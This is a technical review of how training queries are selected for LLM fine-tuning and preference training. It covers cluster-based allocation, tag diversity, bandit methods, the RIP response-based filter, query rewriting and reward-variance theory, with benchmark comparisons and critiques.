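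Survey statisticians divide populations into groups for another reason, to estimate an average more precisely. In stratified sampling, they sample each group separately and weight its result by its share of the population, pⱼ. The variance of the estimate is Σ pⱼ² σⱼ² / nⱼ, where σⱼ is the standard deviation within group j and nⱼ is the number sampled from it. For a fixed total sample, Neyman allocation minimizes this variance by making nⱼ proportional to pⱼσⱼ. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's responses is acceptable, and the true figures are 98% for coding, 50% for writing, 80% for homework and 50% for medical queries. The standard deviations are then 0.14, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the best allocation of 1,000 queries is about 408, 417, 133 and 42. The standard error is 0.76 points, compared with 1.1 for a simple random sample of the same size.

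Neyman allocation is a good way to build a test set, but it can be a bad way to choose training queries. Weights correct for oversampling in an estimate, but in ordinary training each extra writing query pulls the model further towards writing. Neyman allocation also gives no labels to a cluster in which every response is bad, because the standard deviation there is zero, even though the model may have the most to learn from that cluster.

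### Does spreading queries out help?

Yu, Chen and colleagues compared several selection methods for supervised fine-tuning. They selected 10,000 of the 196,000 instructions with answers in the WizardLM dataset and trained Llama-2-7B on them. The scores below are averages over six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Selection method | Average score |
|---|---|
| k-center | 42.7 |
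| Random | 43.8 |
| k-means, nearest to each centre | 44.6 |
| k-means, random within clusters | 45.2 |
| k-means, weighted by quality within clusters | 46.2 |

Random draws within clusters beat plain random selection by 1.4 points, and the team takes this as evidence that diversity helps. But their quality-weighted method gives each cluster a budget proportional to its size, and if the random version does the same, as their description suggests, it produces the same mix on average as plain random selection. A cluster with 2% of the pool would get exactly 200 places, where plain random selection would give it 200 give or take about 14. Such a small change seems unlikely to add 1.4 points. The team also reports the cluster method at its best value of k, while plain random selection has no k to choose, so some of the lead probably comes from picking the best of several runs. Quality weighting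 adds another point, but that isn't evidence for diversity.

The worst method in the table, k-center, is a form of coreset selection, which chooses a small subset to stand in for the whole pool. It picks queries to minimize the largest distance from any query in the pool to its nearest selected query. A common approximation starts from one query and repeatedly adds the query farthest from those already selected. The argument for k-center assumes that a query's benefit changes smoothly across the embedding space, by at most L·r over a distance r. If every query lies within r of a selected one, then its benefit differs from that of its nearest selected neighbour by at most L·r. But the queries farthest from everything else are often garbled text or fragments of code, and k-center tends to select them, which may explain why it scored 1.1 points below random selection.

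Gholami and colleagues tested spreading more directly. They trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, with GRPO on 10% of a pool of mostly mathematical questions, using an automatic checker as the reward. When they chose questions only by spreading the budget evenly across clusters, average accuracy on four external benchmarks was 8.23%, compared with 10.38% when they chose questions at random and 7.86% for the untrained model. These are single runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Gholami and colleagues suggest that many questions in curated sets are already too easy for the model, and spreading the budget evenly does nothing to avoid them.

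### Measuring diversity with tags

Embeddings group queries by overall similarity, but a developer may care more about what each user is trying to do. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT label queries with short descriptions of the user's intentions. The request for a polite email to a landlord might get tags such as "email writing", "tone" and "dispute". ChatGPT had no fixed list to choose from and produced over 100,000 different tags. The team dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. They then merged different spellings, which left 7,157, and tags with similar meanings, which left 6,587. They also combined tags that nearly always occur together. When GPT-4 checked a sample, it judged the tags correct for 96.1% of queries and the meaning of a tag consistent across queries in 86.6% of cases.

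The tags are used to measure a dataset's diversity, which is the share of all known tags that appear in it at least once, and its complexity, which is the average number of tags per query. Lu and colleagues select queries by sorting them from most tags to fewest, then going down the list and keeping each query that has a tag not yet covered. At the end of the list, they clear the record of covered tags and repeat the process with the remaining queries until they have enough.

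This procedure chose 6,000 of 306,044 conversations, which together covered every tag and averaged 16.6 tags each. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on them scored 6.44 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test judged by GPT-4. Vicuna scored nearly the same, 6.39, with the same base model and about 125,000 conversations, roughly 20 times as many.

Separate experiments on the two measures are more informative about diversity. With the average number of tags per query held at about 5, scores rose with tag coverage, though they were fairly flat between 50% and 90%. A random sample of 6,000 queries covered 71.9% of the tags and did about as well as a selected set with 70% coverage. So random sampling captures much of the diversity, and the tags it misses are necessarily uncommon. Complexity also seemed to matter, since all ten sets with between 6.7 and 16.6 tags per query beat the random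 sample, which averaged about 4.5.

These results come from supervised fine-tuning and carried over poorly to preference data. Yu, Yuan and colleagues applied a similar diversity filter to 20,000 WildChat queries, dropping those whose tags were already in the selection, and trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the remaining 9,952. This was one of several filters they compared with their own method, which judges a query by its responses.

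| Training queries | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| 9,952 chosen for tag diversity | 40.1 | 41.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 8.3 points, which is well beyond sampling error on 805 queries. The uncorrected rate fell by only 4.8 points, so the model's answers probably also became longer. The Arena-Hard score rose by 2.5 points, which is within chance for 500 queries. The two results may differ because the filter removed everyday requests, which have common tags, and AlpacaEval contains more of these requests than Arena-Hard. But the comparison doesn't include a random subset of 9,952 queries, so it can't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of training on half as much data.

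### Estimating what a cluster is worth

So far the allocation has depended only on the size of each cluster. A developer could instead estimate how useful each cluster is and sample more queries from the more useful ones. Estimating 150 cluster averages is much easier than estimating 100,000 separate query values, and an average over many queries is less noisy than any single score.

The developer first labels a pilot sample from each cluster, say 20 queries, and scores each query's benefit, for example by its influence. The average of the 20 scores estimates the cluster's mean benefit, but imprecisely. Suppose scores vary within clusters with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the standard error of each average is 0.067. If all 150 clusters had the same true mean of 0.10, the highest pilot average would still be around 0.28 by chance, and a developer who trusted it would spend the budget on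 a cluster that is no better than the others.

The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the overall mean:

estimate = w · (pilot average) + (1 − w) · (overall mean), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here σ is the standard deviation within clusters, τ is the standard deviation of the clusters' true means, and n is the number of pilot queries. If τ = 0.05 and n = 20, then w is about 0.36, and a cluster with a pilot average of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.136. With 200 pilot queries, w rises to 0.85 and the estimate to 0.185. In practice the developer estimates τ and σ from the pilot data, which is called empirical Bayes.

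The rest of the budget can then go to clusters in proportion to their estimates, or the developer can keep learning while spending. The second option is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must choose which to play. Each cluster is a machine. Quad, the pretraining method of Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, scores a cluster as

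average influence + α · √(2 ln N / Nⱼ),

where Nⱼ is the number of times the method has sampled from cluster j and N is the total over all clusters. The second term is a bonus for clusters that the method has rarely tried. With the team's α of 0.002 and N = 1,000, a cluster with an average influence of 0.0015 and 10 visits scores 0.00385. That narrowly beats a cluster with an average of 0.0030 and 100 visits, which scores 0.00374. At each step Quad samples from the top clusters, computes influence scores for the sampled texts, updates the averages, and keeps texts that exceed a threshold.

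On nine tasks, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on Quad's selection averaged 42.94%, compared with 41.55% for random selection. Taking texts only from the 150 clusters with the highest influence gave 42.04%, and taking them from the top 500 gave 42.48%. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues conclude that the bandit balances quality and diversity better than a fixed cut-off. But Quad's 42.94% comes from the settings that scored best on these same nine tasks. With other values of α or of the threshold, it scored between 42.07% and 42.45%, slightly below the top 500 clusters. The results therefore support the use of cluster influence more strongly than the use of the bandit.

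Other teams have changed what counts as a machine or how its reward is defined. *ClusterUCB* (2025) uses the same kind of bonus for fine-tuning towards a target task, but clusters examples by their gradients instead of their text. It then selects the highest-influence examples among those it has scored, so clustering only saves computation. For reinforcement learning, *DUMP* (2025) treats each data source as a machine and turns the scores into sampling probabilities, so no source drops out completely. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists the choice of reward and the size of the units among the remaining weaknesses of bandit methods for pretraining.

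Yu, Chen and colleagues estimated each cluster's usefulness from the model's own answers. They trained the model on a third of the budget, had it answer the instructions it had just trained on, and used a reward model to compare each answer with the one in the dataset. In the next round, they gave more weight to clusters where the dataset's answers were much better. This raised Llama-2-7B's average score from 46.2 to 46.9. The data chosen with Llama-2 also raised Mistral-7B's score from 54.5 to 55.3, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's from 61.2 to 59.6, slightly below the 59.9 from random selection. A cluster's usefulness to one model may therefore be a poor guide to its usefulness to a stronger one.

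Gholami and colleagues' full method uses the current policy to judge how useful questions are. They begin with three typical questions from each cluster, 450 in all, and sample eight answers to each from the policy. A question is useful to GRPO if some answers are right and others wrong, so they predict this for every untested question from its 64 nearest tested neighbours. Clusters with a higher average prediction get more of the budget, though a cluster averaging 0.6 gets only about 2.2 times as much as one averaging 0.2, regardless of their sizes. Within each cluster, they train on the questions with the highest predictions and use the results to improve later predictions.

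Over three runs, this method averaged 13.25% on the external benchmarks, compared with 10.01% for a random 10%. Replacing only the predictions with random scores gave 10.02% in a single run, so the gain seems to come from the predictions rather than the clusters. Making all the predictions at the start gave 10.03%. The benchmarks cut answers off at 512 tokens, so a model could also score higher by learning to finish sooner.

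Standard bandit methods assume that each option's reward stays the same, but training on a cluster changes what is left to learn from it. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) allows for this change. It embeds queries with the policy itself and divides them into a tree of broad groups that split into narrower ones. To pick a query, it starts at the top of the tree, draws a random value for each branch based on its current estimate and uncertainty, and follows the branch with the highest value. If one branch has an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and another has 0.4 with 0.2, the second is chosen about 31% of the time, so uncertain branches still get tried. The result then updates the estimates for that query and the branches above it. A surprising result also makes the method discount older evidence. A result two standard deviations from the estimate cuts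 the weight of earlier results to under 2%. McKenzie and colleagues report that the sampling strategies they compared trade off the strength of the training signal, the range of problems covered and relevance to the final test.

None of these papers tests cluster-level estimates on preference data. Quad was built for pretraining, ClusterUCB and *Diversify and Conquer* concern fine-tuning on example answers, and the other three concern reinforcement learning. Yu, Chen and colleagues leave alignment to future work. Two recent papers use clustering in preference training, but not to choose queries. *AMPO* (2025) uses a k-means-style coreset to choose among responses. *GAW-PO* (2026) clusters the gradients of chosen responses to decide how much weight individual tokens in rejected responses should get, and using four clusters raised its score only from 47.82 to 47.94. In the nearest equivalent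 on preference queries, Ai2 added or removed one domain at a time and retrained while developing *Olmo 3*. This measures a group's usefulness directly, but for a few broad domains instead of 150 narrow clusters.

A pilot on preference data would need ratings for only 3,000 queries, 20 from each of 150 clusters. At the roughly four cents a query that GPT-4o's ratings cost for *Tulu 3*, that would be about $120, plus the cost of generating responses. Choosing the benefit score is harder. In the influence experiments described earlier, preference pairs with middling scores made better training data than those with the highest scores, so a developer who spent the budget on the clusters with the highest average influence might get less useful pairs.

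### Same topic, different lessons

An embedding may well put four queries about rental deposits in the same cluster even though they train different skills. One user wants a polite email, another asks whether the landlord is breaking the law, a third wants a letter translated, and a fourth needs to work out the interest owed. These queries train tone, legal caution, translation and arithmetic, respectively. Queries in different clusters can also train much the same skill, as when the email and a poem each have a 100-word limit.

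A cluster's average can hide its best queries. Suppose, for simplicity, that the effects of queries add up. Half of the 100 queries in cluster A each add 0.04 points and the other half each subtract 0.02, while every query in cluster B adds 0.015. A's average is 0.01, so a developer who ranks clusters by average chooses B, and 50 queries from B add 0.75 points. The best 50 queries in A would have added 2 points.

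Gholami and colleagues measured how often this kind of mixture occurs. In 76.8% of the clusters they evaluated, the model solved some questions every time and failed others every time. Difficulty varied only 7.8% less within their clusters than within random groups of the same sizes. In a sample of 2,000 questions, cluster membership explained 11.3% of the variation in how much the answers to a question differed in reward. That figure overstates how informative the clusters are, because 150 random groups would explain about 7% of the variation in a sample of that size by chance.

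Nearby questions still helped somewhat to predict a question's usefulness. On held-out questions, predictions from the nearest neighbours correlated with measured usefulness at 0.16 for the untrained model and 0.36 for the trained one, while random neighbours gave correlations near zero. The 10% of questions with the highest predictions from the trained model's neighbours were 48% more useful than average. These predictions can improve a large selection but can't reliably judge a single question. Usefulness means only that the answers were partly right and partly wrong, and the result comes from one small model and questions with checkable answers.

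A developer can run the same check on preference data before relying on clusters, by scoring a pilot sample and comparing how much the scores vary within clusters with how much they vary within random groups of the same sizes. If the variation is about equal, the clusters don't help predict benefit, and the developer could try grouping by intention tags or gradients instead. If it differs only slightly, as Gholami and colleagues found, the clusters can limit repetition, but the developer has to choose mostly within them, using evidence about individual queries.

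## Judging a query by the quality of the responses it draws

Suppose a chat log contains the fragment "landlord deposit flat 14 months" with no question attached. A developer can discover that this is a poor training query by asking a language model to rate its usefulness, or by having the policy answer it many times and seeing how bad the answers get. Rating the text takes much less compute, but responses can also reveal problems that depend on the policy and don't show in the text.

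### Rating the text

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to rate the queries in five public preference datasets from "very poor" to "excellent", and a reward model to score the responses already in the datasets. In most of the datasets, the chosen responses to better-rated queries had higher rewards, so the two ways of judging a query broadly agree. The main exception was a coding dataset, where the chosen responses to "very poor" queries scored well above the trend. Many of these queries contradicted themselves or left out information, but the responses made sensible assumptions and still contained working code.

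Text ratings did not work well as the only filter. After DPO on queries rated good or excellent, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 53.29 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 53.96 after training on all the *Tulu 3* preference data, the strongest of the five datasets. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 58.18 with the filtered queries and 59.56 with the *Tulu 3* data. The comparison is imperfect because the filtered set drew on all five datasets, and the benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. When Djuhera and colleagues combined text ratings with filters for reward and task type, the averages rose to 56.04 for Llama and 62.05 for Qwen.

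### Rejecting Instruction Preferences

Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP) judges a query only by its responses. Yu and colleagues, from Meta and two universities, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. The method rests on two hypotheses about unclear, incomplete or contradictory queries. They draw poor responses, because the queries don't make clear what the user wants, and more varied responses, because the model fills in the gaps differently each time.

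To apply RIP, the developer samples 64 responses to each query from the policy and scores them with a reward model. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, y⁺, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, y⁻. The developer then computes three measures:

- the reward of the rejected response, r(y⁻|x)
- the length of the rejected response
- the reward gap, r(y⁺|x) − r(y⁻|x)

A query passes if the reward and length of its worst response are above the medians for the whole pool and the reward gap between its best and worst responses is below the median. Yu and colleagues also tried cut-offs at the 25th and 75th percentiles, but the medians worked best. In their main experiment, the medians were 0.126 for reward (as scored by the reward model, ArmoRM), 1,878 for length (presumably in characters, so about 300 words) and 0.042 for the gap. A query whose 64 responses score between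 0.13 and 0.16 passes if the worst one is long enough. A query whose responses score between 0.10 and 0.19 fails, even though its best response is better.

Of the 20,000 queries, 4,538 passed. If the three measures were unrelated, only one in eight, or 2,500, would have passed, so the measures are correlated. An appendix table gives the last condition as a gap *above* 0.042, but this looks like a misprint because it contradicts the text, and because the half of the queries with smaller gaps gave better results on a validation set than the other half.

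The first measure compares raw rewards across queries, which is risky because the Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences in reward between responses to the same query. ArmoRM learned partly from absolute ratings, which may reduce the problem, but it could still give low scores to every response of a certain kind, such as very short ones.

RIP saves training time but requires generating many responses. Sampling 64 for each of 20,000 queries takes 1.28 million, or about 280 for every query that passes. With 8 responses per query, the gain on the validation set was 58% as large as with 64.

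### How the filtered queries performed

Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 20,000 WildChat queries and on subsets picked by different filters. Some filters used ratings from Llama 3.1-405B, which judged each query five times, either as useful or not useful or on a scale from 0 to 5. Two others used the chosen response. Perplexity measures how improbable that response is under the model. Instruction-following difficulty is the model's average loss per token on the response with the query, divided by its loss without it. If these losses are 1.2 and 2.0, the ratio is 0.6, and a higher ratio means that the query helps the model less in predicting the response. For both measures, the team dropped queries with low values, assuming they were too easy. A last filter kept queries whose chosen and rejected responses shared more of their words.

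| Training queries | Number | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| All | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| All, with milder rejected responses | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Text rated useful | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Text rated highly from 0 to 5 | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| Higher perplexity | 14,851 | 45.6 | 40.8 | 43.4 |
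| Higher instruction-following difficulty | 9,902 | 47.6 | 32.2 | 42.2 |
| More shared words | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP without the gap measure | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

RIP clearly beats training on the full set, but it clearly beats the other filters only on AlpacaEval. There it scored 9.4 points higher than the full set and 8.8 higher than the next-best method, far more than chance would explain. The smaller training set doesn't explain the gain either, since the useful-or-not rating kept about as many queries and scored only 45.5. On Arena-Hard, RIP beat the full set by 5.2 points, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. (The abstract lists this gain as 8.7%, which matches neither the difference in points nor the relative gain of 13.7%.) But RIP's interval does overlap with those of the useful-or-not rating and the shared-words filter,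 and on WildBench RIP was only 0.4 points ahead of the 0-to-5 rating.

The third row is a control that keeps every query but replaces the worst response with one at the 25th percentile of the scores. This gave over half of RIP's gain on Arena-Hard and almost three-quarters of its gain on WildBench, but no gain on AlpacaEval. On the first two benchmarks, much of the trouble with the full set may have come from pairing the best response with the very worst, rather than from the queries.

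RIP also improved results in three other settings. Each cell gives the figure without and then with the filter.

| Setting | Queries | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B, WildChat | 40,000 → 17,725 | 54.3 → 67.7 | 70.5 → 82.9 | 55.3 → 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, HelpSteer2 | 10,161 → 5,081 | 25.2 → 34.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 37.1 → 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, WildChat, rewards from Llama 3.1-405B | 16,837 → 5,999 | 40.1 → 44.3 | 41.1 → 42.5 | 42.5 → 43.9 |

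HelpSteer2 has two human-rated responses per query, drawn from ten models. The gains there show that the approach doesn't depend on ArmoRM or on the policy's own responses. Filtering HelpSteer2 by text ratings helped less, giving 27.8, 29.5 and 37.2. The choice of reward model still seems to matter, since the gains in the last row are less than half as large as with ArmoRM.

### Which measure does the work

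The gap measure adds little to the other two. Without it, the filter keeps 6,762 WildChat queries, and the model trained on them scores within a point of the full RIP model on all three benchmarks. The second hypothesis, about varied responses, therefore has much weaker support than the first. Other experiments on gaps have mixed results. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), pairs with larger gaps trained better models, but in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), results fell sharply when training used only the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps.

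Yu and colleagues also tested each measure alone, using ArmoRM to score the trained model's answers to 470 validation queries. Training on all 20,000 queries gave an average score of 0.1831, and full RIP gave 0.1898. With the best cut-off for each, filtering by the rejected response's reward gave 0.1880 and filtering by the chosen response's reward gave 0.1841. So it seems a developer can learn much more about a query from its worst response than from its best. Scoring the answers with ArmoRM favours measures based on ArmoRM's own scores, but this applies equally to both rewards.

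*Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) offers an explanation based on the DPO gradient, which shrinks for each pair as the policy learns to separate the two responses. If the rejected response is obviously bad, the policy soon has almost nothing left to learn from the pair. A decent rejected response keeps the comparison difficult for longer. This explains why the quality of the rejected response matters, but the argument is about pairs rather than queries, and it would apply equally to a clear query with one terrible response.

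Length is the most questionable of the three measures, because filtering on it could just train the model to write longer answers, which AI judges tend to like. On HelpSteer2, the best filter used length alone, with a minimum of 1,303 for the rejected response, so the result listed for RIP there uses neither reward nor gap. But on AlpacaEval, the RIP model's answers averaged 2,048 characters, slightly fewer than the 2,134 of the model trained on all the WildChat queries, and the length-controlled score rose too.

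The more serious problem is that length depends on what the user asked for. A request for a two-sentence text message to a landlord should get a response far below 1,878 characters, so the query will fail the test when the model follows the instruction. The WildChat sample contained 646 queries that asked for a very short reply to a chat message. Yu and colleagues report that about 90% of the rejected responses to these queries fell in the shortest quarter, and that the rewards for these responses were higher than average for rejected responses. (The same passage also puts these rewards in the lowest quarter, which is hard to reconcile with an above-average reward.) They suggest that short conversational replies are generic and give the model little to improve on. This may be true, but it concerns how useful the queries are for training this particular model, and it doesn't make them unclear.

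The length measure therefore changes the mix of tasks as well as the quality of the queries. It favours queries that call for a few hundred words of text, about the length the models write on AlpacaEval. That could be one reason RIP's advantage over the other filters is so much larger on AlpacaEval than elsewhere. A developer could reduce this effect by applying the medians within clusters, so that requests for short replies are compared only with one another. But a cluster made up entirely of meaningless fragments would then keep some of its members.

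### From bad responses to bad queries

To test whether RIP removes poor queries, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B rate the text of WildChat queries from 1 (useful) to 5 (harmful). They counted a query as low-quality if both models gave it a 4 or 5. RIP reduced the share of such queries from 22.9% to 8.9%. Filtering on the rejected response's reward alone reduced it to 10.4%, on its length alone to 13.9%, and on the reward gap alone to 17.7%.

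If these percentages hold for the whole sample, most of the queries RIP removed were not low-quality by this standard. About 4,580 of the 20,000 queries were low-quality, and about 400 of those passed, so low-quality queries made up only about 4,180 of the 15,462 rejected, or 27%. About 9% of low-quality queries passed, compared with 27% of the others. It is also doubtful that removing low-quality queries produced the gain on AlpacaEval, because filtering by Llama 3.1-405B's ratings should remove them more directly and didn't raise the AlpacaEval score.

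The team looked at what the queries in some of the rejected groups had in common. One group contained 804 film-script fragments and another contained 279 queries that were mostly story extracts, with no indication of what the user wanted. The first hypothesis fits both groups well. But another group of 466 was mostly requests for comic stories about a fictional character, which are usually clear enough. Llama 3.1-8B tended to avoid writing them in any detail, so about 95% of the rejected responses fell in the lowest quarter for both length and reward.

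A clear query can also fail because it is difficult. Suppose a user asks how much interest a landlord owes on a deposit after 14 months, and the policy gets the arithmetic wrong in one response out of twenty. The chance of at least one wrong answer among 64 responses is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%. With two responses, it would be about 10%. Because RIP takes the worst of 64, it is very sensitive to occasional failures, which a developer might want to train away.

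The 70B results are further evidence that passing depends on the policy. Under the same numerical thresholds, 44% of WildChat queries passed with the 70B model and 23% with the 8B model. Part of the difference comes from sampling 32 responses per query for the 70B model instead of 64, since the worst of 32 is usually less bad than the worst of 64. But the larger model probably also writes better answers to the same kinds of query.

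Yu and colleagues concede that queries with large gaps between responses are not necessarily low in quality. Many are technical, such as a question from a user who gets an "access denied" error when copying files to a server. They hypothesize that such questions are too unspecific and that this, combined with the large gap, makes them less helpful for training. A query like this has at least two possible problems, though. The wording may leave out something that any reader would need, or the policy may lack the knowledge to answer.

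A developer can check whether a query is badly worded or just too hard for the policy by giving it to a stronger model. If even the stronger model's worst response is good, the wording is probably fine. The decision to train on a clear query that the policy answers badly should then depend on the query's difficulty, rather than on a label of "low-quality". *Rufus-Air* uses a similar check, dropping mathematics problems that a stronger model can't solve.

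### Writing new queries from the ones that pass

Yu and colleagues also used the filtered queries to generate new ones, a method they call Self-RIP. They showed the policy eight random queries from the 4,538 that had passed the filter and asked it for more like them. They then removed near-copies and requests involving images, and applied RIP's reward and length thresholds to the remaining queries. They compared Self-RIP with Self-Instruct, an established method, using eight examples from unfiltered WildChat queries for the latter.

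| Examples shown to the policy | Filtered afterwards | Number | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | No | 20,000 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 41.0 |
| Unfiltered | Yes | 16,261 | 58.3 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| Passed RIP | No | 20,000 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 44.8 |
| Passed RIP | Yes | 18,812 | 60.2 | 42.1 | 42.5 |

(The main text gives the first WildBench score as 40.0, but two appendix tables give 41.0.)

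Showing the policy better examples helped on all three benchmarks. For the queries based on RIP examples, the second round of filtering raised the AlpacaEval score by 6.6 points but lowered the other two scores by 1.6 and 2.3. Training on the full method's queries also gave a WildBench score 3.1 points lower than training on the 4,538 real queries. The team's claim that Self-RIP outperforms human-written queries is true of the unfiltered ones, but Self-RIP beats the filtered ones only on AlpacaEval.

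Of the Self-RIP queries, 94% passed the reward and length thresholds, compared with 81% of the Self-Instruct queries and 34% of the real ones. A model asked to invent queries apparently produces mostly ones it can already answer at length.

### Rewriting poor queries instead of dropping them

Changing a query's wording and having the same model answer again tests more directly whether the wording is at fault. Lee and colleagues did this with 32,000 queries from UltraFeedback. The policy wrote two responses to each query. If the lower of the two rewards was below 0.13, GPT-4o criticized the query on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and answerability, and then rewrote it. This cycle could repeat up to three times. The team also tested RIP and a simpler reward filter on the same data, training Llama 3-8B with DPO.

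| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 7.15 | 27.8 |
| Original queries | 11.90 | 39.7 |
| Reward filter | 9.00 | 34.1 |
| RIP | 8.63 | 29.7 |
| Rewritten queries | 18.78 | 47.8 |

RIP did harm in this experiment, whereas Yu and colleagues found that it helped. The data may explain part of the conflict. WildChat is a raw log, while UltraFeedback is a curated dataset in which Djuhera and colleagues found that over 75% of queries rated good or excellent. A filter therefore has fewer bad queries to remove from UltraFeedback and discards more good ones. The policy was also at an earlier stage of training than Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, so it probably had more to learn from ordinary queries. If the RIP test used only two responses per query, as the rest of the experiment did, its measures would also have been much noisier. Losing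 data seems to have been a general problem in this setting, because filtering the rewritten queries cut their score from 18.78 to 10.09.

The study gives the first hypothesis some independent support. In a sample of 1,500 queries, those with high text ratings had better best and worst responses than those with low ratings. Rewriting the queries also improved both, especially for the poorly rated queries. In a small check with human annotators, the majority agreed with the reward model about whether a query needed rewriting in 23 of 30 cases, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 60% to 90%.

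The link between better wording and better responses is weaker for individual queries. Lee and colleagues correlated the improvement in each of the seven ratings with the rise in reward, and none of the correlations reached 0.1, so each rating explains less than 1% of the variation in how much a rewrite helped. Much of the benefit also came simply from having GPT-4o rewrite the queries. The AlpacaEval score was 16.23 when it rewrote every query once without the criteria, and 19.54 when it used them. When a different reward model labelled the pairs, rewriting raised the score only from 11.71 to 13.86, so part of the original gain probably depended on using ArmoRM for both steps.

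Rewriting costs about a quarter of a cent per query in calls to GPT-4o, far less than the four cents or so that the *Tulu 3* team paid for ratings. It makes most sense when queries are scarce, as in a specialist field. A developer with a log of millions can drop a doubtful query and take another. Human judges found that 11.6% of the rewrites no longer asked for the same thing. Rewriting and dropping queries both leave the policy with less practice on vague requests, which real users will keep sending, so a developer who wants the model to handle such requests should keep some of them in their original form.

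## How far the responses to a query differ

RIP treats a large difference between a query's best and worst responses as a bad sign. Other selection methods favour queries with a large difference, because a policy learns little from comparing two equally good responses. For example, if all the emails a policy writes to a landlord are polite and complete, a labeller has little basis for preferring one, but if some of them threaten the landlord, the choice is easy and the policy can learn from it.

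### Three measures of spread

Papers use three quantities to measure how far the responses to a query differ. Reward variance is the average squared distance of a response's reward from the mean reward, over responses sampled from the policy. The reward gap, as in RIP, is usually the reward of the best sampled response minus that of the worst. Preference variance is the variance, over pairs of sampled responses, of the Bradley-Terry probability σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) that response i is preferred to response j. Each pair counts in both orders, so the mean probability is always 0.5, and preference variance can't exceed 0.25.

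Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. In the two pairs whose rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response is preferred with probability 0.731. In the pair whose rewards differ by 2, that probability is 0.881. The squared distances from 0.5 are 0.053, 0.053 and 0.145, and the preference variance is their average, about 0.084. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the differences, so the preference variance stays the same. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes every preference nearly certain and raises the preference variance to 0.24997.

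Preference variance therefore depends heavily on the scale of the reward model's scores. It is roughly the reward variance divided by 8 when rewards differ by much less than 1, but when rewards differ by many points, it mostly reflects the share of pairs that aren't ties. In the main RIP experiment, the median gap between the best and worst responses was 0.042, which corresponds to a preference variance of at most about 0.0001.

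The three measures can rank queries differently even on one scale, as these invented examples with five responses each show:

| Rewards | Reward gap | Reward variance | Preference variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 2.56 | 0.093 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.129 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 | 8 | 10.24 | 0.100 |

If one response has a reward of 4 and the rest have 0, raising the 4 to 8 doubles the gap between the highest and lowest rewards and quadruples the reward variance, but hardly changes the preference variance. Preference variance is highest when all the responses differ from one another.

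### Reward variance and flat objectives

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow when reward variance is low, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. For example, if the policy gives response A with probability p and response B otherwise, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the policy's log-odds for A is p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B). With p = 0.5 and a reward difference of 1, the slope is 0.25. It falls to 0.0025 if the difference is only 0.01, and to about 0.001 if the difference is 1 but the policy gives A 99.9% of the time. In both of these cases, training changes the policy slowly because the slope is so small.

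Their theorem puts a lower limit on the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. This limit is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training queries, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the limit tenfold. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. The new part of the proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

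To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with ArmoRM standing in for the true reward. One reward model ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them rewards that were closer together, which cut the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. The true reward rose much more slowly with this reward model than with learned ones that ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's responses correctly but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. After one epoch, variance correlated 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Each condition was run three times, but the correlations come from only a handful of reward models.

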